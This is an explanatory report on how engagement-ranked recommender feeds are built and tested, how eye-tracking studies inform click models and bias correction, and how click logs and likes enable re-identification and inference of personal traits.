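# Recommender systems optimised for engagement, and the attention data used to build them

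## How a feed is ranked from records of behaviour

A recommender system is software that picks and orders items, such as posts, videos or products, for a particular user. Social networks, video and music services and online shops use them because they hold far more material than anyone could look through. Most recommender systems learn from records of past behaviour. They estimate how likely a person is to click on an item, watch it to the end, like it or reply to it, and they put the items with the highest estimates at the top. Engagement is the usual word for measurable use of a service, including clicks, likes, replies, shares, time spent and return visits. Engagement ranking means ordering items by predicted engagement.

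The older type of social network feed is chronological, showing posts from the accounts a user follows, newest first. *What We Know About Using Non-Engagement Signals in Content Ranking* (Cunningham, Pandey and colleagues, 2024) reports that most large platforms now rank mainly by predicted engagement, and that Instagram and Twitter (now X) switched to it in 2016 and Reddit in 2021. The paper grew out of a one-day workshop with staff from seven platforms, so some of its claims about industry practice rely on the participants' own accounts.

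Platforms measure engagement from logs of what users do, and people disagree about what a rise in it means. Steven Roberts of Monash University, quoted in eNCA's *Amusing or addictive?* (2026), argues that platforms favour provocative material because "outrage drives engagement and engagement drives profit". Susan Li, finance chief of Facebook and Instagram's owner Meta, called extra reshares and time spent "strong indicators of better content-to-user matching" in the company's *Second Quarter 2026 Results Conference Call* (2026).

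### The click log

A click log is the stored record of what a service showed a user, where on the screen, and what the user did. An invented line might look like this:

```
2026-12-01 08:14:07 | user 58213 | video 90417 | slot 3 | recommended |
watched 14.2 s of 18.0 s | like 0 | reply 0 | share 0 | not_interested 0
```

A log entry might show that on a Tuesday morning, user 58213 saw video 90417 third in the feed, played 79 per cent of it and moved on without pressing anything. Real logs have similar fields. *Yambda-5B* (2025), which describes a research dataset from the streaming service Yandex.Music, lists for each listen the track's length, the percentage played, and a flag for whether the listener found the track unaided or through a recommendation.

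The 14.2 seconds are an implicit signal, which is behaviour that the service records without the user meaning it as an opinion. This measure is called watch time for video and dwell time for text and images. If the user had pressed "not interested", the log would also contain an explicit signal, which is a deliberate statement of preference, like a survey answer or a topic chosen in a menu. Sources classify likes differently. *Yambda-5B* counts them as explicit feedback, while Cunningham and colleagues class them as engagement, partly because other people can see them.

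Implicit data and ratings can both mislead. *Evaluating Music Recommendations with Binary Feedback for Multiple Stakeholders* (2021) points out that a listen may mean only that a song was on in the background. Implicit data also seldom shows what people disliked. Ratings are optional, so people tend to rate when they feel strongly, and they rate more of the things they like.

### From billions of posts to one screen

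Meta (2023) described how Instagram ranks posts in Explore, the section where people go to find something new. The system has billions of posts to choose from and very little time, so it first narrows down many posts with calculations that take little computing power, then runs more demanding ones on the few that remain.

The system first gathers candidate posts. Some come from simple rules, such as what is trending, and some from a search for posts that resemble those the user has liked, saved or shared. Explore also uses a pair of neural networks called Two Towers. One network turns facts about the user into a list of numbers, and the other does the same for a post. Training adjusts both networks so that a user's list is close to the lists for posts the user engages with.

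*Recommender Systems as Control Systems* (De Pasquale, Dean and Frasca, 2026) explains the underlying arithmetic with films. Each user u has a vector p and each film i a vector q. The predicted score is their inner product, s(u,i) = p · q, which is found by multiplying the matching numbers and adding the results. In an example with invented values, the first number runs from horror (−1) to romance (+1) and the second from comedy (−1) to drama (+1). For a viewer at (0.9, 0.6), *Titanic* at (0.8, 0.7) scores 0.72 + 0.42 = 1.14, while *Scary Movie* at (−0.7, −0.8) scores −1.11 and is left off the list. Models of this family typically use vectors of 20 to 100 numbers learned from the log, so the dimensions have no names.

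The method is fast because the system can work out the posts' vectors in advance. But neither network can use information about a particular user and a particular post together, which Meta says is usually the most powerful kind. A heavier model does use it, but only on a short list of posts. According to Meta's *Instagram Explore AI system*, updated in June 2026, the first step retrieves up to 1,500 posts and a light model cuts them to 100.

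For each of those 100, the heavier model predicts the chances of many actions, including following the author, saving the post, looking at it for more than five seconds, watching more than 95 per cent of a video, giving up on a reel (a short video) within three seconds, and pressing "Not Interested". Instagram's main feed ranks posts from followed accounts in a similar way. Meta's *Instagram Feed AI system* describes a light model that selects about 700 posts and a relevance score for about 500 of them. One of the predictions is how likely the first post is to keep the user spending time in the feed for that session. Meta's *Journey to 1000 models* (2025) mentions similar models outside the feed, which choose which comments to show, which notifications count as important and whom a user might tag.

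The system then combines the predictions into one number per post, sorts by that number and adjusts the order. It may drop or lower posts that other models flag as harmful, and break up runs of posts by one author. As the user scrolls, the system logs their behaviour and trains the models on the new records. Meta said that this retraining could happen every hour for Explore.

### The ranking score

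The number that decides the order is the ranking score, usually a weighted sum of the predicted probabilities:

score = w(like) × P(like) + w(reply) × P(reply) + … − w(see less) × P(see less)

P(like) is the estimated probability that this user will like this post, and each w is a weight that the company sets. Meta gave a formula of this form for Explore without disclosing the weights, and the code that X released in 2026 has the same structure.

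An invented case shows how much depends on the weights. Two posts compete for the top place on one person's screen.

| | Post A | Post B |
|---|---|---|
| Probability of a like | 10% | 4% |
| Probability of a reply | 1% | 4% |
| Score with both weights at 1 | 0.11 | 0.08 |
| Score with replies weighted 10 | 0.20 | 0.44 |

With equal weights, A ranks first. If the company sets the reply weight to 10, B scores more than twice as high as A, although the posts, the reader and the predictions are unchanged. B overtakes A once the reply weight exceeds 2. A negative weight can reverse the order again. If there is also a 2 per cent chance that the reader presses "see less" on B, and that action has a weight of −15, B's score falls by 0.30 to 0.14.

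Cunningham and colleagues report that working formulas often contain hundreds of further terms and adjustments for context. Most platforms also give substantial weight to quality scores, which rate an item, for example as spam or clickbait, regardless of who is looking at it. "Engagement ranking" is therefore shorthand for a score in which predicted engagement is the largest part. A published set of weights soon goes out of date because the weights change often, as the Knight First Amendment Institute's *Twitter showed us its algorithm. What does it tell us?* observes.

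Setting the weights is partly automatic. In Bayesian optimisation, one method Meta describes, engineers choose a metric to raise and set limits for other metrics, and a search procedure tries different settings on live traffic. This can take more than a month when there are many settings to tune. A quicker method is to learn from old data how changes in a model's test results translate into changes in user behaviour, then use those predictions to search for settings without testing each one on live traffic.

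### How a change ships

A new weight or model normally has to pass an A/B test before everyone gets it. The company randomly assigns some users to the new version and others to the old, then compares what the two groups do. Because the assignment is random, a difference too large to be noise must come from the change.

Cunningham and colleagues describe launch tests that run for one to two weeks and track metrics such as clicks, posts seen and quality measures. Teams also withhold new features from a group of users, called a holdout, typically for six to twelve months, to measure the combined effect of a long series of changes.

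Single changes tend to have small effects. A change that Meta called its largest single-release ranking improvement on Reels raised sessions on Instagram by 0.15 per cent. Only a very large test could detect a difference that small, but Instagram has two billion daily users. Small gains also add up when a company ships many of them.

A longer test can reverse the result of a shorter one. Cunningham and colleagues describe an experiment in which Facebook removed many of the quality terms from the feed ranking for a random group of users. After a month, the group was seeing about 0.4 per cent more posts than other users, which a launch test would have counted in favour of dropping the terms. After two years, the group was less active than other users.

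Clicks and minutes spent respond to a ranking change within days, but satisfaction with the platform, let alone general well-being, seldom moves enough for an ordinary experiment to detect, even when the change is large. Cunningham and colleagues warn that these null results do not prove that platforms have no effect on either. In practice, though, these measures rarely stop a launch because experiments so seldom detect a change in them.

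### Data that depends on earlier rankings

Every model in the funnel is trained on records of user behaviour, which depend partly on what earlier versions of the funnel showed. Users cannot like a post they were never shown, so a missing like may mean that the user was not interested or never had the chance to see it. De Pasquale and colleagues call this exposure bias. They also list other biases: users choose what to react to, copy one another, and click more on items near the top (position bias).

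If replies have a weight of 1, post A goes to the top of the feed, thousands of people see it, and the estimate of its appeal becomes precise. Post B sits far down the feed, where few readers see it, so its 4 per cent reply rate remains a guess. At Yandex.Music, recommendations led to 48.74 per cent of the 4.65 billion listens in *Yambda-5B*, so nearly half of those listens reflect what the service recommended as well as listeners' taste.

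Explore's design adds to the feedback loop because Meta trained the light model to predict which posts the heavier model would rank highest. If the heavier model ranks some kind of post too low, the light model will tend to filter that kind out earlier, and fewer users will see the posts whose success could have corrected the mistake. Engineers can weaken the loop by showing some posts partly at random and learning from the response, though this somewhat reduces immediate engagement. The loop also affects creators. Those whose work becomes popular early get more exposure, and De Pasquale and colleagues note that creators gradually move towards the formats that draw engagement.

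### Why platforms rank by engagement

Meta took in $60.8 billion between April and June 2026, of which $59.4 billion came from advertisements. Li told investors that revenue depends on how engaging the apps are and how well the company earns money from that engagement. The number of ads Meta showed rose by 14 per cent in a year, which Li attributed to growth in engagement and users and to adjustments in how many ads people see.

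Better ranking contributes directly to this. Global time spent on Instagram grew by a double-digit percentage over the same year, and Meta attributed most of the growth to improved recommendations. The investor site MarketBeat reported Li as saying that ranking improvements had raised time spent on Reels by 10 per cent in the previous quarter. Meta's *2026* (2026), a company post from January, credited ranking work in late 2025 with a 7 per cent rise in views of ordinary posts and videos on Facebook. Meta is spending heavily on AI and has good reason to tell investors that the spending works, and these statements don't include the experiments behind them. They are still very strong evidence of what the company is trying to increase.

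Experiments with feeds close to chronological order give firmer support to the claim that ranking increases use. In a 2020 test, people who got such a feed spent on average 20 per cent less time on Facebook and 10 per cent less on Instagram over three months. Several platforms told Cunningham and colleagues of similar losses that lasted for months or years. These comparisons do not isolate the effect of predicted engagement, because the normal feed reflected much else and the alternative usually kept some quality filters. The tests also measured only the effect on people reading the feed, not on those who post, so they do not show what would happen if everyone switched.

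The supply of data, like the money, favours ranking by engagement. Users produce implicit signals whenever they scroll, whereas survey questions reach a small fraction of users and cover a small fraction of posts. On most platforms, at most a few per cent of users use any ranking control other than the follow button. Facebook found in 2022 that people used its negative reactions about 0.5 per cent as often as its positive ones. Because survey answers are scarce, platforms train models to predict how other users would have answered. Five of the seven platforms at the workshop were already using surveys about individual posts, and one of them put the typical correlation between predicted and actual answers at around 0.2, where 1 would be a perfect match.

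Economists distinguish revealed preferences, which are what people's behaviour suggests they want, from stated preferences, which are what they say they want. Engagement ranking relies on revealed preferences, which can conflict with stated ones. Mark Zuckerberg, Meta's chief executive, wrote in 2018 that people engage more with posts close to the limit of what the rules allow "even when they tell us afterwards they don't like the content". Experiments that survey people as well as track their behaviour can test whether engagement is a good measure of benefit to them.

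Some stated preferences favour personalised feeds, however. Australia plans to make platforms offer a way to opt out of algorithmic selection, and eNCA cites a 2025 survey of over 6,000 people in six countries in which only one in five said they would switch personalised recommendations off. Actual use of such a switch would be weak evidence either way, because it depends so much on the default setting. According to an internal Meta document from 2021, which Cunningham and colleagues quote from a court case, 0.72 per cent of people hid the like counts on posts when they had to turn the setting on themselves, while 35 per cent left the counts hidden when they were hidden by default.

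### Audits from outside

Platforms can consult their own logs and test results, but other people mostly have to rely on audits, which are outside tests of a platform's system. Audits use automated accounts, data that users donate, or experiments on real users. The Global Investigative Journalism Network's *Guide pour enquêter sur les algorithmes des réseaux sociaux* is a handbook for reporters doing this sort of work.

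In an audit with automated accounts, a researcher writes software that poses as users, gives each account an age, a country and a habit, such as finishing every video about dieting, and records what the platform serves. If two sets of accounts differ only in that habit, a consistent difference between their feeds comes from the habit. The method is therefore well suited to finding a rabbit hole, a feed that narrows to one kind of content because the user has watched it before. Few people behave as consistently as these accounts, so an audit can show that the system is able to produce a certain feed, but it gives little idea of how many people receive one. It also cannot measure harm, because it has no human subjects.

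Volunteers donate data by downloading their own history from the platform or installing software that records what appears on their screens. Researchers can then see what real people saw, over months or years if the records go back that far. Volunteers may differ from other users, and a platform's export may leave out posts that someone scrolled past. It is harder still to determine why a feed looks the way it does. A feed full of football may reflect the person's taste or the system's recommendations, and after years of each influencing the other, researchers cannot separate the two from the records alone.

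An experiment can show a feed's effects because the researcher assigns feeds at random and then compares how the groups behave and what they say. The 2020 test on Facebook and Instagram, which academics ran with the company, was an experiment of this kind. Other researchers work without the platform's help, using a browser extension that reorders the feed on the user's own machine, though an extension can only rearrange or remove what the platform sends. Most of these studies last weeks or months, and they change the feeds of a few people while their friends and the creators they follow carry on as before. Averages can also hide larger effects on some users. Cunningham and colleagues point out that a 1 per cent change across all users may be a 10 per cent change for a tenth of them.

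## Eye-tracking studies and the reading of click logs

A click log records which items a service placed on the screen, but not which of them the user saw. If someone clicks the third of ten search results, the log has no click for the other nine, but this person may have read and rejected the first two and never looked at the last six. Zhao, Chang and colleagues (2016), in *Gaze Prediction for Recommender Systems*, call the difference between rejected and unseen items critical, because skipping an item is a reaction to it only if the user noticed it.

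Eye tracking can separate the two cases. It needs special equipment and volunteers, so researchers have mostly used it to learn how people look at a page, and then applied those findings to other users' click logs.

### From gaze to fixations

An eye tracker films the eye and estimates where on the screen the person is looking, for example by comparing the centre of the pupil with a reflection on the cornea. The output is a stream of coordinates, which is hard to interpret directly because the eye moves in jumps. *Accurately Interpreting Clickthrough Data as Implicit Feedback* (Joachims, Granka and colleagues, 2005) describes two phases of eye behaviour. During a fixation, the gaze rests on one spot for about 200 to 300 milliseconds, and this is when people take in most of what they read. During a saccade, the eye jumps to the next spot within 40 to 50 milliseconds, which is probably too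 fast for the reader to absorb much.

de Leon-Martinez, Kang and colleagues (2025), in *RecGaze*, set out the conversion for a tracker that took 90 readings a second. Their software discarded readings that fell outside the screen and calculated how fast the eye was moving between the rest. It grouped slow stretches into fixations and threw out any shorter than 60 milliseconds. It then matched each fixation to whatever occupied that spot, such as a film poster or a button, after correcting for how far the person had scrolled. What remains is a timed list of the things each person looked at.

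The list contains errors. This tracker could be off by about 60 pixels at the longest viewing distance. The 2005 recordings showed no fixation on the clicked result for between 0 and 18 per cent of clicks, depending on the result's rank, mostly because of the limits of the equipment. A fixation also shows only where the eye pointed. People can notice a short word at the edge of their vision, and they can stare at a poster while thinking about something else.

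### Changing the order of Google's results

Joachims and colleagues wanted to know whether clicks on search results could replace people's own judgements of relevance. They asked students at Cornell University to answer ten questions, such as where the tallest mountain in New York is, starting from Google. The first phase produced usable eye-tracking recordings of 29 students, who looked at the first and second results almost equally often but clicked the first far more. They looked less at results after the second, and less again after about the sixth, where they had to scroll.

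People may click the first result because it is first, or because Google has put the better result there. To find out which, the researchers ran a second phase in which a server between the students and Google altered some of the pages. Of the 16 people with usable recordings, six saw Google's normal order, five saw the top two results swapped, and five saw the whole list reversed. None of the participants suspected that results were being altered. Separate judges rated how promising each result looked.

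The counts below are for pages where the judges preferred one of the top two results and the student clicked only one of them.

| Order shown | Better result, according to judges | Clicked only the first | Clicked only the second |
|---|---|---|---|
| Normal | First | 19 | 1 |
| Normal | Second | 5 | 2 |
| Swapped | First | 15 | 1 |
| Swapped | Second | 10 | 7 |

The first result drew more clicks than the second even when the judges thought it was worse, so relevance alone doesn't explain the clicks. Joachims and colleagues call this trust bias, meaning that people rely on the search engine to have put the best result on top.

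The numbers are small, and the statistical test treats every page as independent although six people produced all the normal-order pages. Different people in the swapped group showed the same tendency, which is some reassurance. Trust may not fully explain this tendency. In the first phase, students who clicked the first result had looked at the second beforehand only 57 per cent of the time, so some may have stopped at the first acceptable answer.

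Reversing the list changed behaviour more visibly. Students examined more results, and the average rank of the ones they clicked moved from 2.66 to 4.03. They also clicked worse results. Among clicks on the top five places, the average clicked result ranked 3.27 in the judges' ordering, where 1 is best, compared with 2.67 for the other two groups. So a click depends partly on the other results shown, and the same result could attract more clicks when the rest of the page is worse.

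Joachims and colleagues therefore suggested reading clicks as comparisons. If someone skips the second result and clicks the third, the third is probably better than the second. In the first phase, these comparisons agreed with the judges 80.8 per cent of the time, which is impressive for data that is free to collect. Guessing would have scored 50 per cent, and two judges agreed with each other 89.5 per cent of the time. However, Joachims, Swaminathan and Schnabel (2016) point out in *Unbiased Learning-to-Rank with Biased Feedback* that the comparisons have a serious flaw as training data. Each one favours a lower result over a higher one, so a system that learns only from them tends to reverse its own ranking.

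### Two models of a click

A click model is a formula for how an item's position and appeal combine to produce clicks. The simplest is the position-based model. It starts from the idea that people click only what they have examined, which gives

P(click) = P(examined) × P(click, if examined)

Two simplifications follow. The chance of examination depends only on the item's rank k, and the chance of a click after examination depends only on the item i. If e stands for examination and r for relevance, then

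P(click on item i at rank k) = e(k) × r(i)

Relevance here means only the chance that a person who examines the item will click it.

Suppose people examine rank 1 on 80 per cent of page views and rank 5 on 20 per cent. Item A, at rank 1, gets a click on 8 per cent of page views, and item B, at rank 5, on 4 per cent. Dividing the click rates by the examination rates gives a relevance of 0.08 / 0.8 = 0.10 for A and 0.04 / 0.2 = 0.20 for B. B therefore appeals to twice as large a share of the people who see it, even though A gets twice as many clicks. A system trained on raw clicks would keep A above B, which is how position bias enters a ranking.

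In the cascade model, people start at the top, examine each item in turn and leave as soon as they click one. They reach rank k only if they clicked nothing above it. Writing r(1), r(2) and so on for the relevance of the items at each rank, the chance of a click is

P(click at rank k) = r(k) × (1 − r(1)) × (1 − r(2)) × … × (1 − r(k−1))

The same log now makes A the better item. Everyone examines rank 1, so A's relevance is 0.08. If the first four items together drew clicks on 20 per cent of page views, the other 80 per cent of people went on to rank 5, and B's relevance is 0.04 / 0.80 = 0.05. The results differ because a fifth of people look at rank 5 in the first model and four fifths do in this one, and the log alone does not show how many actually looked.

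Craswell and Taylor (2008), in *An experimental comparison of click position-bias models*, tested several explanations of position bias by altering the order of results on a major search engine. The cascade model best explained clicks at the early ranks, while a model in which attention simply declines down the page fitted poorly. In the Cornell recordings, people looked down the page in order on average, but less strictly than the cascade model requires. Before clicking the third result, students had looked at the second 83 per cent of the time and the first 74 per cent. They also looked at the result just below the one they clicked about half the time.

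### Weighting clicks to correct the training data

Once engineers have an estimate of how often people examine each rank, they can correct the log itself. Each click gets a weight of one divided by the examination probability at its rank. This is known as inverse propensity weighting, the propensity being the chance that the person examined the item at all. For 1,000 page views, the position-based example becomes:

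| | Item A, rank 1 | Item B, rank 5 |
|---|---|---|
| People who examine it | 800 | 200 |
| Clicks in the log | 80 | 40 |
| Weight of each click | 1 / 0.8 = 1.25 | 1 / 0.2 = 5 |
| Weighted clicks | 100 | 200 |

The last row is the expected number of clicks on each item if all 1,000 people examined it. This works for any rank, because the expected weighted clicks from one page view are e(k) × r(i) × 1/e(k), and the examination terms cancel to leave r(i). *To Model or to Intervene* (2019) explains that clicks further down count for more in training than clicks near the top.

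Joachims, Swaminathan and Schnabel proved that the same cancellation applies to the error a ranking model is trained to reduce. On average, the model learns what it would have learned from people who examined every item, provided that every rank has some chance of being examined. An item without a click adds nothing to the sum, so the method does not require deciding whether the user rejected it or missed it.

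A few dozen volunteers in a laboratory cannot supply examination probabilities for every page design. Joachims and colleagues instead used a small experiment on the live system, in which they randomly swapped results from lower ranks into the top place, so that differences in a result's click rate would reflect its position. If results get clicks on 8 per cent of page views at rank 1 and the same results get 2 per cent at rank 5, people examine rank 5 a quarter as often, and this ratio is enough for training. When Joachims and colleagues tried the method on a working search engine, the search results improved substantially.

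A wrong estimate brings the bias back in another form. If people examine rank 5 on 40 per cent of page views, then B's relevance is 0.10, no better than A's, and a weight of 5 gives B double the credit it should get. Rarely seen positions cause a different problem, because where only 1 per cent of people look, each click counts as 100 and a few accidental clicks can distort the training.

The weights can also fail because the click model behind them is wrong. In the simulations reported in *Cascade Model-based Propensity Estimation* (2020), weights from the position-based model worked well when the simulated clicks followed that model. When the clicks came from a cascade-type model instead, the trained system ranked results considerably worse after the same number of clicks.

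### Where the search models fail

Streaming services and shops often arrange recommendations in a carousel interface, a stack of titled rows that users can scroll sideways to see more items. Designers of click models for these pages borrowed most of their assumptions from web search, because for years nobody had published eye-tracking data on carousels.

*RecGaze* provided the first such dataset. de Leon-Martinez and colleagues tracked 87 people in Bratislava and Amsterdam as they chose films from pages modelled on Netflix's. Each page had ten rows, one per genre, and each row held 15 films in order of popularity, with five visible at a time. Clicking an arrow showed the next five. Each participant worked through 40 pages, and the dataset covers 3,477 interactions (pages with recorded behaviour). On 30 of the pages, participants could pick any film, taking 57 seconds on average. On the other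 ten, they had to choose from their favourite genre or find a named film.

Two analyses of the free-choice pages appeared at conferences in 2026. The first, *Riding the Carousel* (de Leon-Martinez, Kveton and colleagues, 2025), tracked how people's gaze moved from film to film. People usually started at the top left and worked down, as they do with search results, although they often went back and forth between the top two rows. They rarely skipped a row.

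Unexpectedly, after people clicked the arrow at the right-hand edge, they read the new set of films from right to left, because their eyes were already on that side when it appeared. A normal ranking puts the best remaining film at the left of the new set, where people look last. The researchers propose reversing the order of every set after the first. Nobody has yet tested whether this helps on a working service, and the finding may not apply to phones or to rows that slide along one item at a time.

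Kang, de Rijke and Oosterhuis (2026), in *Following the Eye-Tracking Evidence*, checked the assumptions behind existing carousel models. The only click model made for carousels assumes that people read a row's title, decide whether the row interests them and only then look at its films. In the recordings, people looked at the first film in the top row on 90.82 per cent of pages and at that row's title on 25.77 per cent. Depending on the row, they looked at the title first in only 2 to 15 per cent of cases. Some of them may still have read it, since a genre name is short and, as *Riding the Carousel* notes, people can see it without fixating on it, but the model's order of events still looks wrong.

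People who clicked a film had almost always looked at nearly all the initially visible films in the rows above it. They had also looked at the visible films in the chosen row, including those to the right of their choice. Kang and colleagues call this an L-pattern, after the shape it makes on a map of the page. A cascade model in which people look from left to right and stop at the click cannot produce this pattern.

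The most far-reaching claim by Kang and colleagues is that an assumption of the position-based model fails for carousels. The model assumes that once people have looked at an item, their chance of clicking it depends only on the item. Films of equal appeal should therefore get equal click rates from the people who looked at them, wherever they appear. The genres appeared in random order, so rows near the top should on average have been no more attractive than rows further down. Yet among people who looked at a row's second film, 3.9 per cent clicked it in the top row and 1.3 per cent in the sixth. For the third film the figures were 3.3 and 1.5 per cent. The first, fourth and fifth places showed no significant difference. Kang and colleagues compare the effect to the trust that searchers place in top results.

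Two positions out of five are weak evidence for such a general conclusion. Every participant saw the same 30 pages, so each position held only 30 different films, and a few very attractive ones could shift its click rate. The analysis also counts a single brief fixation as examination. If people glanced at films in the sixth row but read the descriptions in the first, the two rows' click rates would differ even if position had no influence of its own. Either way, dividing clicks by the chance of a recorded look would overrate some films in the top row.

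Both analyses also use the same dataset, in which 79 of the 87 participants were aged 20 to 39. The analyses are good evidence that search models do not transfer automatically, but weaker evidence about how people use carousels in general.

### Cheaper stand-ins for gaze

Services cannot put an eye tracker in front of every user, so researchers have looked for substitutes in data websites already collect. Zhao and colleagues tried to predict gaze on MovieLens, a film recommendation site that shows 24 films in a grid. They tracked the eye movements of 17 students and recorded each film's position, the time spent on the page, and any clicks, ratings or additions to a wish list.

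Their best model for this task treats gaze as a hidden path across the grid. From the tracked students' data, it estimates how often the eye moves between any two positions and how often people act on what they are looking at. It then uses a new user's actions to infer which films that person probably saw. AUC measures the chance that the model rates a randomly chosen film the user looked at above a randomly chosen one the user did not, and guessing gives 0.5. The model scored 0.823 on students whose gaze data was not used to train it, compared with 0.693 for the best model trained on browsing data alone.

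A small amount of eye tracking can therefore be very useful for a single page design. Predicting how long people looked was much harder, and the best model explained only 21 per cent of the variation. Gaze also changed with the task. When students searched for films suitable for a 12-year-old, their fixations became shorter and more scattered.

Another substitute for eye tracking is how long each part of a page stays on screen. Zhao and colleagues cite work by Buscher and others in which this measure, though much coarser than eye tracking, was just as useful for reordering search results. Its value depends on the layout. If 15 posters are visible for 30 seconds, each is recorded as 30 seconds, regardless of which ones the person looked at. A short-video app shows one item at a time, so watch time is a much better indication of what the person was looking at.

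Cursor movement can help show where someone is looking on a desktop computer, since some people point at what they read. In one *RecGaze* recording, the participant's cursor appears to follow the text of a film's description. But phones have no cursor, and a still cursor on a desktop doesn't show where the user is looking.

### Gaze as an input to recommendations

The studies discussed so far use gaze to interpret clicks, but a recommender could also treat a long look itself as a sign of interest. de Leon-Martinez, Moro and Bielikova (2023) tested this in *Eye Tracking as a Source of Implicit Feedback in Recommender Systems*, using recordings that Bielikova and others had made for an earlier study. In that study, people chose one film from a circle of eight, shown either as posters or as titles. After cleaning, the data covered 55 people and 1,159 screens.

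The researchers trained a standard recommendation model on ratings from MovieLens and added each participant's clicks. Three further versions also included films that the participant had looked at for longer than a threshold set relative to that person's average. Each version then predicted which of the eight films the person chose on screens left out of its training data.

| Data about the participant | Correct first guess | Average rank of the chosen film |
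|---|---|---|
| None (random order) | 12.5% | 4.500 |
| Clicks | 13.2% | 4.488 |
| Clicks and gaze, high threshold | 13.03% | 4.494 |
| Clicks and gaze, middle threshold | 12.08% | 4.541 |
| Clicks and gaze, low threshold | 14.06% | 4.415 |

The best version beat clicks alone by less than one percentage point, or about ten screens out of 1,159, a difference chance could easily produce. The other two did no better than clicks. The low threshold also included 93 per cent of the films shown, so it hardly separated films that held people's attention from those that did not. Some of the lists came from the participants' favourite categories, so merely adding the films on display could have given the model information about their taste. The study had no comparison that would rule this out.

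Zhao and colleagues cite an experiment by Puolamäki and others in which eye movements, combined with other people's ratings, helped to predict whether a document was relevant. When Zhao and colleagues weighted clicks by predicted gaze, this improved the prediction of later clicks only under certain conditions. They attribute this to the recommender putting the films it predicts people will like where people look most, which makes the effects of position and taste hard to separate.

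It is also unclear how well a model trained on some people's gaze would work for other users, groups or tasks. *Understanding User Behavior in Carousel Recommendation Systems for Click Modeling and Learning to Rank* (2023) raises this doubt and outlines a plan to use eye tracking mainly to build better click models.

New devices may provide more gaze data. de Leon-Martinez and colleagues expect virtual-reality headsets and smart glasses to make it routinely available to recommender systems. Zhao and colleagues thought privacy concerns might keep it from being widely used. The *RecGaze* team kept the raw recordings out of its public dataset because someone could use them to link participants to their data elsewhere.

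## What click logs and gaze data reveal about a person

Records of clicks and eye movements create two privacy risks. One is re-identification, which is working out whose record it is after names have been removed. The other is trait inference, which is using the record to estimate a fact the person never disclosed, such as their politics or health. Removing names does not stop a platform from inferring its users' traits, because the platform knows whose account it is. Two data releases in 2006 showed that removing names is also a weak defence against re-identification.

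### Records without names

In the summer of 2006, AOL published a set of search logs on its research website. According to the World Privacy Forum's *FTC Complaint About Search AOL Data Releases* (2006), the logs held 21,011,340 queries from 657,426 accounts over three months. Each account appeared only as a number, but that number linked all the account's searches. User 4417749 had searched for landscapers in Lilburn, Georgia, for house sales in a particular subdivision, and for several people called Arnold. *AOL Releases Massive Amount of Search Data* (Schneier, 2006) quotes the New York Times report that traced these searches to Thelma Arnold, a 62-year-old widow in Lilburn, who confirmed that they were hers. AOL took the data down and apologised.

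Film ratings don't contain names and places, as search queries often do. In October 2006 Netflix, then a DVD rental service, published 100,480,507 ratings from 480,189 subscribers and offered a million dollars for a better recommendation method. Each record listed films, scores and dates. Netflix told contestants that even people who knew all their own ratings probably couldn't find themselves in the data.

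*Robust De-anonymization of Large Datasets* (Narayanan and Shmatikov, 2008) showed that a stranger could identify a person in an anonymised dataset from a handful of film ratings. The algorithm scores every record by how closely its ratings and dates match what the attacker knows about a few films the target has rated. Each film's weight is one divided by the logarithm of the number of subscribers who rated it, so a film with 100 ratings counts 2.5 times as much as one with 100,000. The algorithm reports a match only if the best score exceeds the second best by more than 1.5 standard deviations of the scores.

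| What the attacker knows | Records singled out |
|---|---|
| 8 ratings (2 may be wrong), dates within 14 days | 99% |
| 2 ratings, dates within 3 days | 68% |
| 8 films outside the 500 most rated (2 may be wrong), no dates | 84% |

The method works because hardly anyone's list of films resembles anyone else's. Narayanan and Shmatikov expected it to work on other large collections of individual purchases or recommendations, where one person's record also rarely resembles another's.

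These percentages come from tests that simulated an attacker's knowledge by copying Netflix records and adding errors. For a more realistic trial, the researchers compared the public ratings of a few dozen users of the film site IMDb with the Netflix records and found two apparent matches. The matching records scored 28 and 15 standard deviations above the next best, so the matches are very unlikely to be due to chance, but nobody checked with the two people. The trial was too small to show how many subscribers an attacker could name this way.

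One of the matched records included ratings of political documentaries and films about Jesus, from which the researchers guessed the person's politics and religion. Those guesses are much less certain than the match, because someone can dislike a documentary but agree with its politics.

### Traits from likes

Kosinski, Stillwell and Graepel (2013), in *Private traits and attributes are predictable from digital records of human behavior*, measured how accurately Facebook likes predict private traits. They used data from 58,466 American volunteers, who had shared their likes and profiles and, in many cases, taken psychological tests. They built a table with a row for each person and a column for each of 55,814 things people had liked. They compressed each row to 100 numbers or fewer, much as a recommender compresses a user's history, and fitted a simple statistical model for each trait. They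 tested the models on people whose data had not been used to fit them.

The table gives AUC scores (0.5 is guessing) for telling apart two random people, one from each group.

| Trait | AUC |
|---|---|
| African American or white | 0.95 |
| Male or female | 0.93 |
| Gay or straight (men) | 0.88 |
| Democrat or Republican | 0.85 |
| Christian or Muslim | 0.82 |
| Gay or straight (women) | 0.75 |
| Relationship status, smoking, alcohol and drugs | 0.65 to 0.73 |
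| Parents together until the person was 21 | 0.60 |

Few of these predictions depended on obvious clues. Fewer than 5 per cent of the users labelled gay had liked an explicitly gay page, so the model relied on popular pages such as Britney Spears's, each of which changed the odds slightly. Liking the page for curly fries was among the best predictors of high intelligence. Avoiding pages explicitly linked to a trait is therefore not enough to hide it.

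Personality is harder to predict. Kosinski and colleagues found a correlation of 0.43 between predicted and measured openness to experience, and weaker ones for the other traits. Later reviews of many studies, summarised in *Applying explainable artificial intelligence methods to models for diagnosing personal traits*, found average correlations of roughly 0.3 to 0.4. A correlation of 0.4 accounts for only 16 per cent of the variation between people. *Predicting individual-level income from Facebook profiles* (Matz, Menges and colleagues, 2019) reported a correlation of 0.43 for income, using the likes and status updates of 2,623 Americans.

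### Language models as profilers

Kosinski and colleagues needed thousands of people with known traits to fit their models, but general-purpose language models have removed that requirement. In *When Ads Become Profiles*, Chen, Tag and colleagues (2025) gave Google's Gemini 2.0 Flash only the 435,314 advertisements that 891 Australian volunteers had seen on Facebook. The model described each advertisement, predicted six traits from each browsing session, and then combined the results into one profile per person. The comparison column shows random guesses weighted by each group's share of the Australian population.

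| Trait | Language model | Random guesses |
|---|---|---|
| Gender | 76.4% | 49.9% |
| Employment | 62.5% | 46.9% |
| Education | 44.4% | 26.6% |
| Party preference | 41.6% | 19.9% |
| Age (seven brackets) | 40.8% | 14.9% |
| Income (12 brackets) | 9.0% | 8.3% |

The gains are real but smaller than the table suggests, because the volunteers were not typical Australians. Always guessing the gender that is more common in the census was right only 36.5 per cent of the time, so always guessing the other gender would have been right about 63.5 per cent of the time without using any advertisements. For employment, always guessing "full-time" was right 56.7 per cent of the time. Guesses of exact income brackets were no better than chance, although Matz and colleagues had found a clear signal in likes and posts.

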